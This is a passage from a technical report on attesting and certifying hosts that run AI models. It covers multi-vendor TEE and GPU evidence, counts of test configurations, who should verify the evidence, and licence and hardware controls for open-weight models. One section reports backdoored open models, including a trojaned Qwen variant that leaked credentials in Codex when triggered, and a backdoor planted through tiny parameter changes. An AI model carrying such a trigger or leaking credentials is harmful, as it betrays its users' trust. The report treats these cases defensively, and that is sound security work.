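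Studios also tend to find out when their protection has failed, because pirates distribute the film. The licensor can then try to trace and block the compromised player. A state that steals a model may use it in secret for years, so the developer may never know that a host needs to be revoked. If the developer does find out, it can refuse the host any further keys. This is faster than waiting for new discs to reach the shops, but it doesn't recover the stolen copy.

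The developer has the advantage of far fewer machines to watch. At 1.5 cents per key set, nobody can afford to inspect each television, and the licensor doesn't know who owns it. A developer with 50 customer hosts can record every processor's identifier, visit the buildings, and pay for a serious review of the server design. It can also buy the product on the open market and examine it, as the HDCP and AACS licensors both reserve the right to do. For the example host, that means ordering the same Dell server and paying a laboratory to attack it. The owner is still alone with the machine between visits, so the hardware has to meet a much higher robustness standard than a television.

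In attestation, the top key that a chip maker uses to certify its chips is much like HDCP's master key. Anyone who obtained NVIDIA's top key could create certificates for GPUs that don't exist, and revoking those certificates one at a time would be as futile as it was for HDCP. Accepting only known chips would still help if the developer had recorded each chip's public key at installation. The developer should also decide in advance what to do with its running hosts if a vendor's top key leaks.

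Some of the contract terms would work well for AI. A fixed sum like AACS's $8 million would spare the developer from proving how much a leak cost it, but it would have to be much larger for a model that cost $50 million to train. The discount for agreeing to revocation is worth copying too. The developer should be more careful with the safe harbour. A bank could reasonably ask for protection from liability if it has passed every test, but the developer would then bear the cost of anything the tests missed.

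CableCARD's main lesson is that a certifier may have a financial reason to hinder the devices it certifies. A developer that earns more from its API than from licences for customers' hosts is in a similar position to the cable companies. It could approve hosts slowly or support them badly without refusing any outright. Customers would have some protection if the developer published its tests and fees and let an outside body hear appeals, as the FCC did for DFAST.

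The developer could also apply the idea behind the integration ban by running its own servers on the same key broker and firmware policy that its customers use. Its engineers would then encounter faulty updates and expired certificates themselves, and would have a reason to fix them quickly. The American experience suggests that this can keep a technology working, but that customers may still prefer to rent.

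## Certifying hardware from several vendors

The example host combines a Dell server, AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. A developer that accepts only this combination has one configuration to approve, but other customers may have Intel servers with older GPUs or want to use a cloud company's own chips. The developer can't reuse much of its work for them, because each chip maker has its own root key, evidence format and reference values, and some also run their own verification service.

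### Why one server needs several checks

AMD's report on a virtual machine includes its security version number and launch policy, according to enclaive's *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*. Intel's processors produce a different report, signed under Intel's root key. The same AMD chip can also need different checks on different clouds. Intel's *What's new* explains that Azure's version of AMD's protection also depends on a virtual TPM, a software form of the TPM security chip, so a verifier has to check the virtual TPM too.

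The GPU adds another set of keys. NVIDIA (2025) describes a public web service that supplies the certificates for its devices. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) is a public draft by the US research organisation MITRE and two companies. It treats the GPU's evidence as an addition to the processor's, never a replacement. A machine with eight protected GPUs has to supply a report for each one, and the whole machine fails attestation if any GPU does.

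The verifier also has to check that the processor and GPU reports come from the same server. Suppose the bank has one server with its GPU in confidential mode and another with the mode off. The bank could combine the processor report from the unprotected server with the GPU report from the protected one, and both signatures would be genuine. Spina and colleagues want the GPU's challenge calculated from the same inputs as the processor's, such as the verifier's random number and the guest's public key. The verifier can then repeat the calculation and reject a GPU report made for another session.

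This stops the bank from reusing an old GPU report, but the bank could still forward today's challenge to its other server. The approved guest has to prevent that. Intel (2026) explains that the guest and the GPU exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel, so the guest should confirm that the GPU report comes from the device at the other end of that channel. A developer should test the forwarding attack on every combination of processor and GPU it approves, because both take part in the defence.

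Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, accepts evidence from the processor and the GPU in one request. Intel checks the processor's report and sends the GPU's to NVIDIA, which returns a signed result that Intel includes in its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel returns no result, and after a long delay the challenge may expire.

Intel lists the H100 and B200 as validated and warns that other GPU types may work but are unverified, so the RTX PRO 6000 in the example host may not work. Intel's C software for collecting GPU evidence also returns an error if any GPU in the server is unsupported. A bank could get this error after replacing one broken card with an unsupported model.

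### Counting the configurations

Suppose the developer wants to support three server models, two processor TEEs (AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX), four types of GPU and two branches of NVIDIA's driver:

3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 configurations

Each of the 48 combinations of hardware and driver needs its own completed profile. Running NVIDIA's nine acceptance tests on every combination takes 48 × 9 = 432 runs, not counting tests of the model's output. The developer needs only 24 physical builds for these runs, because changing the driver doesn't require different hardware. If each server model takes only one make of processor, half of the combinations don't exist, and the total falls to 216 runs without reducing coverage.

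The number is much larger if the developer counts processor generations and GPU modes separately. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, the hardware list for its Kubernetes design, includes four processor generations (AMD's Milan and Genoa, and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids). It lists the H100, H200 and B200 in two modes each, with one GPU or several per virtual machine, and the RTX PRO 6000 in only one mode. With four generations and seven modes, the developer would have 168 configurations and 1,512 test runs.

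The example host uses Turin processors, a generation that isn't on the list. NVIDIA's sample profile mislabels them as Genoa, so an engineer who trusted the label could wrongly conclude that the bank can move the host to Kubernetes.

NVIDIA's documents are also inconsistent about servers with several GPUs. *Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs to go to one virtual machine, even in single-GPU mode, but the *Release Notes* apply this rule only to multi-GPU mode. Under the stricter rule, a Kubernetes server couldn't run eight virtual machines with one GPU each, so the developer should ask NVIDIA which rule applies before certifying that arrangement. Both documents rule out having some of a server's GPUs in confidential mode and others outside it.

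The developer can reduce the 432 runs by treating some configurations as equivalent, but each grouping leaves a particular kind of fault untested.

| Grouping | Configurations | Runs | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 432 | Nothing beyond the limits of the tests |
| One driver branch for every guest | 24 | 216 | A flaw in that driver affects every host |
| H100 and H200 counted as one GPU | 36 | 324 | A fault in only one card's firmware or memory goes unnoticed |
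| Three key-service tests run once per driver branch | 48 | 294 | The guest may react differently on an untested host |
| Every pair of components tested at least once | 12 | 108 | Faults that need three particular components together may go unnoticed |

Using a single driver branch is the easiest saving to make, because the developer supplies the guest image that contains the driver. The developer will still need two branches for a while whenever it moves to a new one.

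Grouping GPUs by generation is risky because chips of the same generation can differ in ways that affect security. The H100 and H200 are both Hopper chips, and NVIDIA supports them in the same modes. The B200 and RTX PRO 6000 are both Blackwell chips, but only the B200 can share a virtual machine with other GPUs, and the RTX PRO 6000's memory is easier for an attacker to reach. Testing one would miss much of what could go wrong with the other.

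Three of the nine tests mostly concern the key service. They cover cases where the service is unavailable, the developer has disabled a key, or the developer has replaced the model or its key. The hardware shouldn't affect the results of these tests much, so the developer could run them once for each driver branch and run the other six on all 48 configurations.

Twelve well-chosen configurations can include every pair of components, though they miss half of the 24 combinations of server, processor and GPU. Changing one side of the machine at a time takes 13 configurations and covers fewer pairs. With that method, the developer tests all six combinations of server and processor with one GPU and driver, then all eight combinations of GPU and driver on one server, with one configuration appearing in both sets. If the server in the second set has AMD processors, the developer will have tested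 Intel's TEE with only one of the four GPUs.

A sensible compromise is to run all nine tests on those 12 configurations and only two on the other 36. The first of the two would confirm that an approved machine receives the key and works, and the second that a machine whose GPU is outside confidential mode does not receive the key. Both tests depend on the processor, GPU and driver working together. This would take 108 + 72 = 180 runs.

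### Two ways to protect an accelerator

The count includes the processor because of how current GPUs are protected. A 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two ways to bring an accelerator into a trusted execution environment (TEE): building the protection into the accelerator, or attaching an ordinary accelerator to a protected processor.

An accelerator with built-in protection isolates its own memory, turns off debugging and performance counters, and signs evidence about itself. In the simplest version, the developer's key goes only to the accelerator. The processor passes along encrypted weights and prompts that it can't read, so it doesn't need a TEE. If GPUs worked this way, the choice between AMD and Intel processors would no longer affect the weights' confidentiality, and the developer could leave that choice out of its security tests.

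The other version needs two TEEs. The guest decrypts the weights inside the processor's TEE, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them over. Intel describes its combination with NVIDIA's GPUs this way, and warns that checking the GPU alone isn't a complete solution. The weights are readable in two places, so the developer has to trust two chip makers, and a flaw in either chip can expose the weights.

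In the bridge design, the accelerator has no TEE of its own, or doesn't use it. The processor's hardware or the hypervisor can let only the protected program reach the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores for that program. Or the whole virtual machine can be the TEE, with the accelerator attached to it. That is simpler, but it puts the entire operating system inside the boundary, so any flaw in the operating system could expose the weights.

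Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the bridge "not airtight" because data travels from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. The security claim for the mid-value commercial model included protection against someone recording traffic on the PCIe connection, so a bridge over PCIe would not meet it. The accelerator also needs its own isolation and memory encryption, with debugging disabled. If the accelerator can't sign evidence, the developer can't confirm these settings remotely, and the owner could swap in an altered accelerator without changing the processor's report.

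A bridge may still be acceptable where the developer trusts whoever physically controls the machine, such as a cloud company running its own chips in its own building. The approval then depends on inspections and the company's promises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders have difficulty verifying restrictions on a cloud company's staff, though Amazon had a third party examine the restrictions in its Nitro system and wrote the guarantee into its service terms. Moving the same machine into a customer's building would weaken the case for the bridge, because other people could reach the connections.

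### What hosts could attest at the end of 2026

AMD and Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs are the best-documented choice. The first general release of NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, in May 2026, supports both makes of processor. Support also depends on the rest of the software stack. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists exact versions for most components and notes that Red Hat's version of the stack offers protected GPUs only as a technology preview.

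The status of the other accelerators is much less clear. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 reports learning at an October 2025 workshop that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Google may have added it since. On Amazon's servers, the Nitro system can attest the image of a protected program, but that evidence doesn't establish what firmware a Trainium chip is running. AMD's Instinct accelerators raise a similar question, because SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's EPYC processors and its report doesn't cover an accelerator in the same server.

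| Hardware | What the host could attest | Who could check it | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | Virtual machine at launch, processor firmware, debug setting | Anyone with AMD's certificates; Intel's service on Azure, in preview | May 2026 |
| Intel Xeon with TDX | Virtual machine at launch, processor firmware, debug setting | Anyone with Intel's certificates; Intel's service | June 2026 |
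| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | GPU model, firmware, driver, confidential mode | NVIDIA's service; local software using NVIDIA's reference values | June 2026 |
| Google TPU | No confidential computing reported | Unclear | October 2025 |
| AWS Trainium | Program image through Nitro; chip firmware unclear | Key service with a policy for Nitro evidence | June 2025 |
| AMD Instinct | Processor side only; accelerator unclear | AMD's certificates for the processor side | May 2026, processor only |

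A developer should treat TPU, Trainium and Instinct chips as unattested until their suppliers provide evidence that outsiders can check. The chips may still be secure. Anthropic, for example, already serves Claude on TPUs and Trainium, and may know much more about them through its contracts than is public.

NVIDIA's next generation of hardware may reduce the number of parts to check separately. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, intends to offer NVIDIA's third generation of confidential computing, which covers processors, GPUs and the links between GPUs. It expected servers with NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to start with selected dedicated machines. It also intends to support a design that combines Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's own Vera processors. Checking such a host would involve fewer vendors' keys and formats, but a dishonest NVIDIA, or anyone who stole its signing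 keys, could falsify the evidence for both the processor and the GPU.

### Common formats and what they leave out

The IETF's attestation architecture, RFC 9334, sets common names for the parties. The host is the attester, the chip maker is the endorser, and whoever supplies the expected measurements is the reference value provider. The developer's key broker, which acts on the verifier's result, is the relying party. The architecture helps two companies divide up the work, but it doesn't define what AMD's or NVIDIA's evidence contains.

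The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT) standardises the names of common claims, such as the challenge, the hardware model and whether debugging is off. In a sample result that Intel published, the entry for each GPU has eight fields with general names and 22 whose names begin with "x-nvidia". A broker that supports only the general names can read the challenge and the overall measurement result, but can't determine which driver the GPU has or whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate.

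The values in these fields may also be unfamiliar. In the sample, the model field contains "GB100", the name of a Blackwell chip. A developer whose licence covers only the B200 has to know which chip name to look for and whether other products share it. The layout also depends on the host's request. Intel's older requests for one GPU return the claims at the top level, while those for several GPUs return them under each device, so the developer needs separate rules for the two.

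CoRIM, the IETF's draft format for reference values, describes each device's hardware and firmware in the same structure, but whoever writes the file still needs to know where a particular measurement belongs. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) therefore proposes additional rules for AMD's evidence. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the files for its networking devices follow CoRIM's sixth draft and may change once the IETF finishes the specification.

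When reference values come from several suppliers, the verifier also has to control who can change which values. Spina and colleagues require it to keep the platform vendor's values separate from the customer's, for instance by using different signing keys. Otherwise, a bank administrator who is allowed to add the hash of a new application could also add the hash of an altered operating system.

SPDM, a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines messages that the guest can use to request a GPU's certificate and signed measurements and to agree on keys for an encrypted connection. Two accelerators can both follow SPDM and still measure different parts of their firmware, so the developer needs each maker to explain what its measurements cover.

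*TrustMee* (2026) proposes keeping vendor-specific code out of the verifier. The host sends its evidence together with a small signed program that checks it. A general verifier checks the program's signature, runs the program and receives the result in a standard form. The paper demonstrates this with evidence from AMD and Intel processors. The design would make new types of processor easier to add, but the developer would have to decide whose signature on the checking program to accept. Trusting the wrong signer could let an attacker supply a program that approves any evidence.

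TRACE, a proposal OPAQUE developed with companies including AMD and Intel, combines several of these standards into one record of what ran on a machine and under which policies. OPAQUE (2026) complains of a "vendor-by-vendor patchwork" of incompatible records. A common record would help a developer compare hosts after they have run a model. The developer would still need to check each chip's signature first, because the record is only as reliable as the evidence that goes into it.

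### OPAQUE's tests on real hardware

OPAQUE told Help Net Security about hardware runs on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. Those runs covered at most two of the eight processor–GPU pairs counted above.

It is unclear whether OPAQUE checked the H100's evidence together with a processor's before releasing one key. An H100 in confidential mode relies on a protected processor, so OPAQUE probably combined it with at least one make of processor. But successful runs on an AMD server, an Intel server and a GPU wouldn't by themselves show that the broker rejects a genuine processor report paired with a genuine GPU report from another machine. The public conformance suite doesn't show this either, because it skips GPU cryptography.

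To support a claim about combined evidence, OPAQUE would need to publish the exact pairs it tested and the results of deliberate mismatches. The mismatches should include a GPU report from another server, a GPU report with yesterday's challenge, and only seven reports from a machine with eight GPUs. Success in Azure and Google Cloud may not carry over to a bank's server, because the cloud company controls the firmware on its machines and may add its own layer to the evidence.

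### Who should check the evidence

The chip vendor has the best information. NVIDIA knows which firmware is genuine and is likely to learn early about a flaw, so a developer that uses NVIDIA's service gets up-to-date reference values with little effort. But NVIDIA then judges its own products. Spina and colleagues point out that the developer also has to trust NVIDIA as a service operator, not only as a manufacturer. This extra trust matters if a government wants to steal one particular model, because ordering NVIDIA to return a false pass for one server would be far easier than putting a backdoor into its chips.

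A cloud company can also verify a processor's report. MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026) describes cloud services that do this and return a signed token, which a key service can use directly. This is convenient for a developer that already trusts the cloud company, but it makes little sense for one that wants protection from the company's own staff, because the company would be vouching for itself.

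MITRE's other option is for customers to run the verifier. A company that rents a cloud server can protect its data from the cloud provider this way. The same arrangement can be dangerous for model weights, because the customer is the bank, which would be approving its own server. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider puts its keys and release policy into an on-premises key service. That is safe only if the bank can't read the keys or change the policy.

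The developer loses most from a wrong approval, which is a good reason for it to run the verifier itself. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that validating attestation evidence can be a challenging engineering task with security pitfalls. Each additional vendor also adds code that could contain mistakes. A developer with only a few customers may be safer using a vendor's well-tested service than a verifier it built in a hurry.

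The developer can't become fully independent of the vendor either. According to MITRE, managed cloud services don't yet offer a way to check a GPU without the vendor's service. Intel's verifier can check GPU evidence locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Local checking therefore helps when NVIDIA's attestation service is slow or down, and keeps NVIDIA from making the final decision on an individual server, but it doesn't protect against a false reference value from NVIDIA.

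Refusing to trust the vendor's service can even make a host less secure. Under MITRE's scheme, a user who rejects all such services treats GPU evidence from them as "not applicable", and a check with that status doesn't count against the host. If no direct check of the GPU is available, the host could be approved based on the processor's evidence alone. The developer should mark GPU evidence as required, so that a host with no GPU report is refused.

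An independent body would have no stake in selling chips or cloud services, and many developers could share its costs. MITRE's categories don't include one, and it isn't clear that any such body checks evidence for inference hosts. An independent body would probably be most useful for testing other people's verifiers. It could keep servers of each type, produce genuine, outdated and mismatched evidence, and publish each verifier's errors. If it also decided every key release, an intruder in its systems could admit bad hosts for every developer at once.

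For the mid-value commercial model, NVIDIA's service is probably good enough for checking the GPU evidence, as long as the developer's own broker applies the policy. A developer with more at stake should run its own verifier and also require a pass from NVIDIA's service. A bug in either would then be less likely to release a key, though an outage at NVIDIA could stop the bank from restarting the model.

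## What certification can do for open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can refuse the decryption key to a host that fails its checks, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model without a key. If Moonshot AI found that a hosting company was running its open model Kimi K3 for criminals, it could complain or sue, but the company would still have the weights. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA conclude in a joint paper that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", because anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour.

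Certification therefore can't control who runs an open model, but it can help the many customers who have to choose a host. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, made the count, which appears in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

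### Hosts that serve the model faithfully

Moonshot and OpenAI publish tests that compare a host's output with expected results, but a host could pass and later switch to a cheaper model. Sharif lists this silent substitution among the threats in a draft submitted to the IETF. The draft covers signing the weights, tying a signing key to one running copy of the model, and using that key to sign each answer.

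*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) describes a similar certificate in more detail. For each answer, the host records the time, the quantization level, the machine's identity, the inference software version, and hashes of the question, answer and weights. The machine's TPM signs the record. A customer can then check the hashes against the answer it received and the weights the developer published.

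A TPM signs whatever record the software gives it. A dishonest host could run a small model and write the large model's hash into the record, so the customer also has to check which software the machine had loaded. Vinjam and Narukulla include this check among their five verification steps.

A correct measurement of the software may not cover the model's weights. Tinfoil is a company that runs containers in protected enclaves. Its documentation, *Model weights*, explains that attestation covers the code and configuration present at start-up, while the weights usually come from disk. Tinfoil therefore pins the expected weights and verifies them separately.

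Open weights make these checks easier in one respect, because anyone can hash the public file, or run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the host's token by token. An independent laboratory could therefore certify hosts of Kimi K3 without waiting for Moonshot to give it the weights. For a closed model, only the developer and those it trusts can do these checks.

The laboratory has to start from the right file, because output tests would probably miss a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered. According to Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the altered model ran in OpenAI's Codex tool and the trigger appeared, it disclosed the project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02%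 of a model's parameters.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise users to check a model's cryptographic signature before they test its behaviour, and to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. A signature exposes changes made after publication, but it can't show that the publisher trained the model honestly. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) describes an approach in which users decide whose claims they trust before they check the signature.

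A bank that runs an open model on its own server may need similar evidence for its auditors. OPAQUE points out that having the weights and controlling the machine doesn't prove that an approved model ran unmodified.

### Protecting the customer's data

Suppose a bank rents a cloud server to run an open model on loan applications. The model is public, but the bank can still withhold the applications until the host passes its checks. The host runs the inference software inside a TEE and sends the bank signed measurements of that software. If they match the values the bank expects, the bank encrypts its prompts to a key that exists only inside the TEE. If the cloud company has loaded a version of the software that saves prompts, the measurements won't match and the bank won't send the applications.

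With an independent certificate, customers would not each have to review the software. If the software is open source and its build is reproducible, an auditor can also publish the expected measurement for everyone to use. The hardware has the same limits as before, so the auditor should state whether the certificate covers physical attacks by a cloud company on its own machines.

The TEE hides a criminal's prompts from the cloud company just as well as it hides the bank's, and no developer is monitoring an open model remotely. A host certified for data protection could still have no misuse controls, so those need a separate certificate.

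### Names and commercial rights

The developer of an open-weight model may keep some legal control over it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that most publicly released models are open-weight rather than open source. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licence conditions and without their training code. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists other conditions customers may face, including limits on commercial use and volume, rules on acceptable use, and a duty to display the developer's brand.

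The terms below come from *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) and, for Qwen, from @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

| Model | Licence | What it means for a host |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta's own | May modify and redistribute the model with a minimal acknowledgement; needs a further licence above 700 million monthly users; may not use the model to improve competing ones |
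| DeepSeek's models | Close to the MIT licence | Very few restrictions |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | May host the model commercially, but gets no general right to OpenAI's trademarks |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Restricted; the 27-billion-parameter version has Apache 2.0 | Commercial use is restricted |

Neither Meta's Llama 3 licence nor the standard MIT and Apache licences require a host to pass a test, but a developer could add that condition. Alibaba, for instance, could release the weights of its largest Qwen model but permit commercial hosting only by companies that pass an output test. A hosting company with a reputation and money to lose would probably comply, while an anonymous operator would ignore the condition.

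Most popular open models have no such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, including 223 with Apache 2.0 and 63 with MIT. The Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who complies with it, so a developer can set stricter terms only for its next release. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to @IT.

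It is also uncertain how far a licence binds people who never agreed to it. The same count of licences includes a legal warning that weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. Courts haven't settled the question. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a developer may have to rely on contract law, and anyone who got the file from a third party could argue that they never made a contract. The Linux Foundation (2026) has released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence written specifically for models, which NVIDIA is adopting for future Nemotron models. But it is permissive, so it isn't designed to give developers more control over hosts.

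A name is probably easier to control, because trademark law doesn't depend on copyright in the weights. Moonshot could reserve a label such as "verified Kimi host" for companies that pass its tests and sue others that use it. American manufacturers similarly had to meet set criteria before calling a television "digital cable ready". An uncertified company could probably still advertise, truthfully, that it runs Kimi K3. The label would work only if customers looked for it, or if marketplaces like OpenRouter gave certified hosts priority.

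### Private derivatives of an open model

A company can fine-tune an open model on private data and keep the resulting weights secret. If a hospital fine-tunes Llama on patient records, for example, only the hospital has the new weights, which may reveal information about the patients. Help Net Security lists such fine-tuning among the reasons for OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). The hospital encrypts the new weights and acts as the model developer, so the key broker releases the key only to hosts that the hospital has approved.

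Corvex sells a similar service for running private models on other companies' GPUs (Corvex, 2026). Its co-founder calls the protection "a certainty", which is too strong because NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it claims for the same GPUs.

Encryption protects only what the fine-tuning added. Anyone can still run the original Llama, and another hospital with similar records could fine-tune it to produce a similar model. Encryption also gives Meta no control, because the hospital holds the key.

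WCM's conformance suite also covers derivative lineage, the record of which model another was made from. This record could help a host work out which licence applies. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that the restrictions in the Llama and Gemma licences generally carry over to derivatives. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives tend to drift from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive or copyleft ones, sometimes departing from the original terms. A host that relied on a derivative's stated licence could therefore unknowingly break the parent's. A lineage record would also show which derivatives to recheck when somebody finds a backdoor in the parent.

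A signed record shows who claims that one model descends from another, but the claim may be false or incomplete. Researchers are trying to detect descent from the models themselves. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* uses NVIDIA's Nemotron family as a test case, because public documentation shows that some Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. Cisco compares signals from the weights, and a second method, VAIL, compares the models' behaviour. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution* (2026) checks whether the knowledge a derivative inherited and the knowledge it discarded together match its supposed parent's knowledge.

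If the derivative is encrypted, outsiders can't examine its weights. The hospital would have to either give an auditor access or run the comparison inside a TEE and publish the signed result.

### Chips that run only licensed workloads

A more drastic idea is to build chips that won't run even a public model without a licence. Ansari describes three designs for limiting what an AI chip computes.

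One design spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip. Each stores the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can change after manufacture, and uses it to check the issuer's signature on a usage allowance. The switch deducts every authorised computation from the allowance and controls logic that the chip needs to work. Each switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. However, the switches have no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

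FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee) puts the control in a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip. A separate processor is easier to protect physically, but an attacker who compromises it defeats the whole system, and nobody has yet published how much the monitoring reduces speed. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. Ansari considers this option the weakest because firmware can access the counters and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

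These designs mostly control how much a chip computes, and it is harder to control which model it runs. If the chip blocked forbidden models by their hashes, a user could get around the block by changing one weight, which would change the hash. The chip would instead have to run only models on an approved list. FlexHEG's guarantee processor might be able to enforce this, since it has access to all incoming data, but researchers would then need approval to run any new model.

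Vinjam and Narukulla propose a much narrower scheme, a model licence bound to one device. A licensing server checks the device's attestation and encrypts the key to the weights so that only that device's TEE can decrypt it. The researchers believe the idea is new, but it closely resembles the key release that developers of closed models already use. One of the researchers has patents pending on parts of their architecture.

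The device-bound licence doesn't stop the device from running other models, so it can't control an open model that is already public. Vinjam and Narukulla also accept a TPM as the TEE. A TPM can guard a key but doesn't run the model, so unless the machine has other protection, the decrypted weights would be in ordinary memory, where an administrator could read them.

Chips could control access to open models only if nearly every chip capable of running one had the lock, and if the lock could withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an assessment that no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms exist, and an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Widespread use would take another four years. If the firms started at the end of 2026, the locks would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

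The most serious practical objection is that the GPUs already in use have no such lock, and running a finished model can take only a few GPUs. vLLM's developers recommend at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for Kimi K3, and smaller open models fit on one GPU. Supporters could reply that old chips wear out and that nobody could quietly collect enough of them for a large project. That is a reasonable answer only for training, which can take tens of thousands of GPUs.

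The lock would also give great power to whoever signs the licences. A government that controlled the signing key could stop other countries' computers by refusing to renew their allowances, and Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to this kind of governance. FlexHEG's designers recommend an open-source root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that outsiders could look for a backdoor in the design, but this would leave open who signs the licences. Several countries could share the power to sign, though they would have to agree before anyone's chips could keep working.

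A licensing body close to the established developers could also hold up a rival's model for months. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. Exempting small workloads would spare most researchers, but it would also exempt a criminal with one server.

Industry would probably resist. In July 2026 the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, @IT reports. NVIDIA would also have to build the lock into most of the chips.

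*Reclaiming “Open AI”* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes building control into the model instead of the chip, by distributing models openly in a form that needs the owner's authorisation to work. This wouldn't require new chips, but the mechanism can't be added to copies that people have already downloaded, and it would have to resist removal by users who have the model file.

### How long gating delays access

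Nothing stops people from running open-weight models, so keeping a closed model's weights secret delays access to similar capability only until an open-weight model catches up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

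Later estimates of how far open-weight models lag range from three to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's index of cyber capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days an open model took to match a proprietary model's score, as of 3 December.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
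| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task that models can complete, data to 1 September | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The lag is longer than the four-month average in cyber capability, where a developer may have the strongest reason to control access. The average itself may also be too low, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by people who run the WeirdML benchmark, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that correction applied in full to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months.

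Bad hosting can push the estimate in the other direction, making a Chinese model seem further behind than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions private may avoid the developer's own service and use a third-party host, which may serve the model badly. Certified hosts would make the lag easier to measure and give customers better answers.

The averages also don't account for whether users can get the hardware. Mozilla measured the four-month gap on hosted services. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more accelerators. On Mozilla's hardware chart, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best for a single GPU scores 23 points below. A state or a large company can therefore run a private copy of a near-frontier model within months, while somebody with one GPU has to wait longer or rent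 access from a host. The host could refuse suspicious customers but isn't required to.

It isn't clear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year, but the trend is too short to make that projection reliable. Developers can also stop publishing their weights, as Meta did when it moved from Llama to the closed Muse Spark.

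Controls on closed models may also affect the lag. The White House has accused Chinese companies of improperly distilling American models. If distillation accounts for part of their progress, limits on model output could lengthen the lag, but securing the weights would not.

With a lag of four months, an open rival to the mid-value commercial model described earlier could appear long before the 18 months of protection are over. The weights would then lose some of their value to a thief, but probably not all. Closed providers still took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure that Tom's Hardware cites.

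For the model with dangerous cyber capability, six or seven months would give defenders time to find and fix flaws before an open model could exploit them. Defenders would need to install their fixes within that time, because attackers would afterward have a comparable model without enforceable filters. The developer would still have reason to protect its own model if it remained better than the open ones.

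## Renewing and revoking a host's approval

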